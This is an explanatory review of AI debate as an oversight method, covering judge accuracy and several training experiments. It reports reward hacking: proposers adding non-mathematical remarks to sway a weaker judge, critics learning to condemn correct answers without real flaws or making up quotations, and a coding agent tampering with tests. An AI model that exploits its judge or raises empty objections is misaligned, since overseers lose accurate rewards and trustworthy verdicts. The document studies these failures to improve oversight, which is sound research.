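None of these debates let people answer "I don't know", the option that AI advice led people to abandon in the film experiments. The confidence ratings in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggest how they might have used it. After reading a debate, people were right 61.3% of the time. They were right 75.0% of the time on the 27.6% of judgements they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only about 56% of the time on the rest, which is little better than guessing.

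A supervisor who acted only on the confident judgements would therefore make fewer mistakes, but would leave nearly three quarters of the questions undecided. One in four of those confident judgements would still be wrong, even though the judges felt at least 85% sure. That accuracy is high enough for deciding which answers an expert should look at next, but too low for approving a medicine.

Researchers could test this directly by giving judges an "I don't know" button and comparing those who read a debate, those who hear from one adviser and those who get no help. They would need to include both questions that the AI system gets right and questions it gets wrong.

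## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates?

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics gained nothing by winning and seldom objected to correct answers. In training by debate, however, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge sides with it. In two experiments from 2026, such training made AI systems better at mathematics. It also taught critics to attack nearly every answer, right or wrong, and in one of the experiments the judge rejected more and more correct answers as a result.

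### One round of training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version of debate training, which they ran at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge provides the rewards instead of a person.

One language model plays both debaters. As proposer, it reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes out a solution. As critic, it reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short response. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, solution and response and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, because a language model can reach different verdicts on the same text. If r is the share of votes that accept the answer, the proposer scores r and the critic scores 1 − r. After each round, training makes high-scoring solutions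 and responses more likely but leaves the judge unchanged.

After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they therefore mostly don't care what the critic does, as long as the proposer ends up giving good answers. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty.

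Because the judge stays the same, debaters can repeatedly earn rewards from any mistake the judge makes regularly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to earn rewards without doing the task well. In a debate, this usually means judge exploitation, which is winning by triggering the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. A proposer can exploit the judge to get wrong answers accepted, and a critic can do so to get right answers rejected.

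### Why critics stop conceding

If six of the eight votes are for an answer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Suppose the critic correctly judges that the answer is right. If it agrees with the answer, all eight votes will probably go to the proposer and the critic will earn nothing. If it objects and wins two votes, it earns 0.25. An objection that wins no votes also earns nothing, so the critic has nothing to lose by objecting.

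When a critic always objects, the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. The method then depends on the judge finding real flaws more convincing than invented ones, because otherwise the critic can earn just as much reward by making flaws up. Locke complained that opponents in the disputations of his day never accepted an answer, and this reward rule encourages AI critics to do the same.

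### Early training with hidden stories

The AI company Anthropic (2023) reported that models in its earlier debate experiments failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds. Its researchers tried having each debater write an opening statement without seeing the other's, but training models this way did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could read only in quotations. For the judge, they trained GPT-4 Turbo to imitate human judges. The judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often after the debater's training than before it. They also trained a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent, to persuade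 the same judge. The consultant became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared several ways of presenting the arguments. The figures are averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
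| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge the case for each answer. The two consultants in the third row never saw each other's arguments, yet the judge did almost as well with them as with a debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Refutation, the main reason Irving and colleagues gave for expecting debate to work, seems to have contributed little.

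Having an opponent may have mattered more during training. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters who did best with the training judge also did best with another model, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the training judge.

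Like other story experiments, this one relied on a hidden text, and its forced choice between two answers couldn't reveal general distrust.

### Selecting the best of many answers

Training is expensive, so Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper substitute in 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random from the 50 and kept the one with the highest score. If k is a solution's rank, from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, its chance of selection is

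(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% if the pick is random. Critiques can be selected the same way, by keeping the one that lowers the judge's score most. The researchers could therefore make each side more persuasive separately, which is hard when both are trained together.

The experiments covered 28 problems in programming, formal mathematical proof and coloured-grid puzzles. Without a critic, selecting programs that the judge liked increased the judge's approval but reduced the programs' accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Adding a critic prevented the loss of accuracy in programming. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved results further on programs and puzzles but worsened them on proofs.

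However, selecting the most persuasive critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, Arcadia Alignment found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the strongest critique mostly did not. This is evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from an increasingly strong opponent, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

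One example suggests that the judge did little checking. A program used a formula to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. With a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic tried a star with two arms, each one step long, and said that the formula gives 6 but the true answer is 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The critic was right about the formula's result, but the true answer is 5, because it takes one step from the centre to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. The program was wrong, as the critic said, but the judge accepted a faulty calculation as proof. The judge had to answer in one word, without working anything out. When the researchers let it reason first on the programming problems, their main conclusions did not change.

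Selecting among a model's samples can only find behaviour that is already in them, but training can gradually produce behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown. Training can also find tricks that work on every problem.

### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which such a trick did appear. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a smaller Llama model as judge. The proposer's answers kept getting more accurate, and its final accuracy was between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on the true answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critics had learned to condemn solutions in harsh language without finding a real mistake. With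 a stronger judge, the same thing happened, but later. Each version was run only once.

The judge behaved as if it had become generally distrustful. Training never changed it, so it had not learned this distrust, but reading a hostile objection every time had the same effect as raising its threshold for accepting an answer. It may also have become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since either change could explain why it rejected more correct answers and reached fewer correct verdicts.

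The proposer could still improve. For example, suppose 80 of every 100 answers are right, and critics raise the judge's threshold for accepting an answer without changing how well it tells right answers from wrong ones (d′ stays at about 2).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16% | 2% |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 60% |
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.84 | 0.50 |
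| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The judge now makes far more mistakes, but a right answer still earns 0.48 more than a wrong one. This kind of training typically compares several answers to the same problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely, so the rewards can all be low as long as right answers tend to earn more than wrong ones.

Developers who want only the proposer may therefore be able to tolerate a distrustful judge. But they could not use that judge to decide which answers to act on, because it would reject half of the correct ones. They also have to consider what else the model has learned, because in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model that developers would keep had also practised attacking correct work as critic. No one has tested whether this makes it less honest outside debates.

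### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school pupils. The judge could solve about two thirds of them on its own. The proposer started slightly below the judge's level but soon surpassed it. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers, but in debate training they used them only for measurement.

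They assessed the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepted and wrong answers it rejected. FP and FN are the numbers of its false acceptances and false rejections. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It can fall because the judge accepts too much or rejects too much. For the judge in the table above, it falls from 0.60 to 0.39, although d′ has not changed. In the report's first worked example, the untrained judge and the suspicious judge both score 0.41. A steady coefficient therefore shows that verdicts are about as informative as before, but the threshold may still have moved.

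Without a critic, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's coefficient fell steadily. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained remarks unrelated to the mathematics that served only to influence the verdict. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

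One late example is a problem in which a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters left after lunch, given that the eighth of nine has already been typed. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first after lunch and confidently answered 128. The judge called this reasoning sound, but the ninth letter may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point during the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704.

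With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. At its peak, the proposer solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

A gain of 2 points is small, and Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the stability. Without true answers, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they admit this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

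The debate runs also changed the model more slowly. Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment four times smaller to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training alone might have postponed some of the exploitation. To rule this out, they would have to train a model without a critic just as slowly until it reached the same accuracy.

### Critics under instructions and word limits

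One set of instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm any solution that had no serious mistakes. Early in training the critic often did so, but by the end it rarely did. Training with instructions to make the strongest case against every solution produced the same behaviour.

Some of the critics' objections were useful. In one debate the proposer found a minimum by using a value that the variables could not take. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against the answer. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

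These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

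The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle flaw in full. A hundred words may be enough to identify a bad step in a competition problem, but a critic who suspects a mistake in a clinical trial's statistics may need several pages. If the judge sees only an unsupported accusation, it can ignore a real flaw or start to believe accusations without evidence.

Instructions also had little lasting effect on the proposer. Kenton and colleagues told it to give convincing wrong answers, and at first it did. After training, it solved problems about as well as a proposer with normal instructions, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. This is encouraging, but instructions are easier to override than a learned habit of dishonesty.

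### Why did only one judge hold up?

Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already solve well, so they limited how much it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think this explains the difference. Their own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. A plausible mechanism is that a critic gets more practice at finding mistakes when more solutions are wrong. If six of 20 solutions are wrong, it can point to a real flaw in six debates out of 20. If only one is wrong, it can earn a reward in the other 19 debates only by bluffing.

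The word limits may matter more. When Kenton and colleagues removed them, the AI critics also dominated the game, even though the problems were hard.

The judge's ability matters as well. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Critics then often made up quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

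No experiment has varied the difficulty of the problems, the word limit and the judge separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. But the two results are compatible, and both suggest that a critic will exploit a judge who doesn't check its objections, unless something limits what the critic can say.

### Could better rules stop empty objections?

One seemingly obvious fix, rewarding the critic for conceding, would give it less reason to expose a wrong answer that the judge liked. Suppose the critic received a reward of 0.3 whenever it endorsed an answer that the judge accepted. It would then object only if it expected to win more than 30% of the votes, and both it and the proposer could be rewarded for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues tried a version of debate that allowed draws, and in preliminary tests it did no better than training without a critic.

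Developers could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. This requires questions with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues found that it worked slowly even then. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it made little progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. Either the judge's votes varied too much for the critic to learn from them, or the judge was too hard to persuade.

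Another approach rewards only confirmed objections. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with a text or program, and an outside validator checks it. For a short biography, the critic might pick a date, which the validator looks up in Wikipedia. The critic's reward is 1 if the date is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the writer's is the reverse. Harsh language doesn't increase the critic's reward, because the validator checks only the claim.

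This worked well for eight-sentence biographies. The writer trained with the critic got 88.9% of its facts right, compared with 86.7% for a writer trained by having every fact checked. Training with the critic also needed 5.7 times fewer checks. Trained critics did better than fixed ones, unlike in the selection experiments by Arcadia Alignment. Fixed critics also did no better than having no critic in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues. A proposer can probably learn to get past a critic that never changes over a long training run. Choosing among 10 or 20 answers would not reveal this.

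A validator is the best available protection against empty objections, but it solves a simpler problem than the one debate was meant for. If an outside source could settle every important objection, people would have little need for a judge. A validator may still help with mixed tasks, for example by confirming that a report misquotes a source and leaving the judge to decide how much the error matters.

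More elaborate rules may be hard for AI systems to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover–estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities instead of having to locate an error. In theory, honest play should win, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or told the judge nothing useful. Guan and Hou argue that training may not find good strategies even when the incentives are good in theory, and that small scale alone does not explain the failure.

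But their models had only about a billion adjustable values, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. They also trained the prover only once every five rounds, for at most 100 rounds. The experiment gives developers reason to be careful about relying on the theorem, but it is weak evidence about how larger models would perform.

### Should the gains carry over beyond mathematics?

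Brown-Cohen and Kenton ultimately want to use debate for what they call fuzzy tasks, such as open-ended research and judging whether code is easy to maintain. They expect AI judges to provide the rewards for such tasks, because people can't read records millions of words long. They also hope that accurate rewards will stop systems from learning bad habits. For example, a programming agent rewarded for tampering with the tests it was supposed to pass may learn to cheat more generally.

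I don't expect the gains in mathematics to carry over to all such tasks. A judge can check an objection about algebra by redoing the algebra, as the judge did in the debate about logarithms. If a critic says that an essay lacks depth or that a research plan ignores the main risk, the judge may have nothing to check. Empty objections are then harder to tell from good ones, and a critic has more to gain by making them.

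There is also some evidence that tricks carry over to new questions more easily than skills do. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on true answers, it earned much higher rewards on the training problems than on new ones. When they used an AI judge instead, the difference was much smaller. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

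Developers would also find it harder to notice that something had gone wrong. Even without knowing any true answers, they could see that a critic was winning almost every debate, but a slow rise in false rejections might look like higher standards. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more capable judge, which takes no part in training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would reveal tricks that work only on weaker judges, but not mistakes that both judges make. Mixing in some questions with known answers would also help, provided the debaters can't tell which ones they are.

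Debate training is best suited to tasks where a critic can point to specific evidence. For example, if an agent has altered a test, the critic can quote the line and a judge can compare it with the original. Such checks don't require agreement about what makes code elegant, and they cover some of the behaviour that developers most want to prevent.
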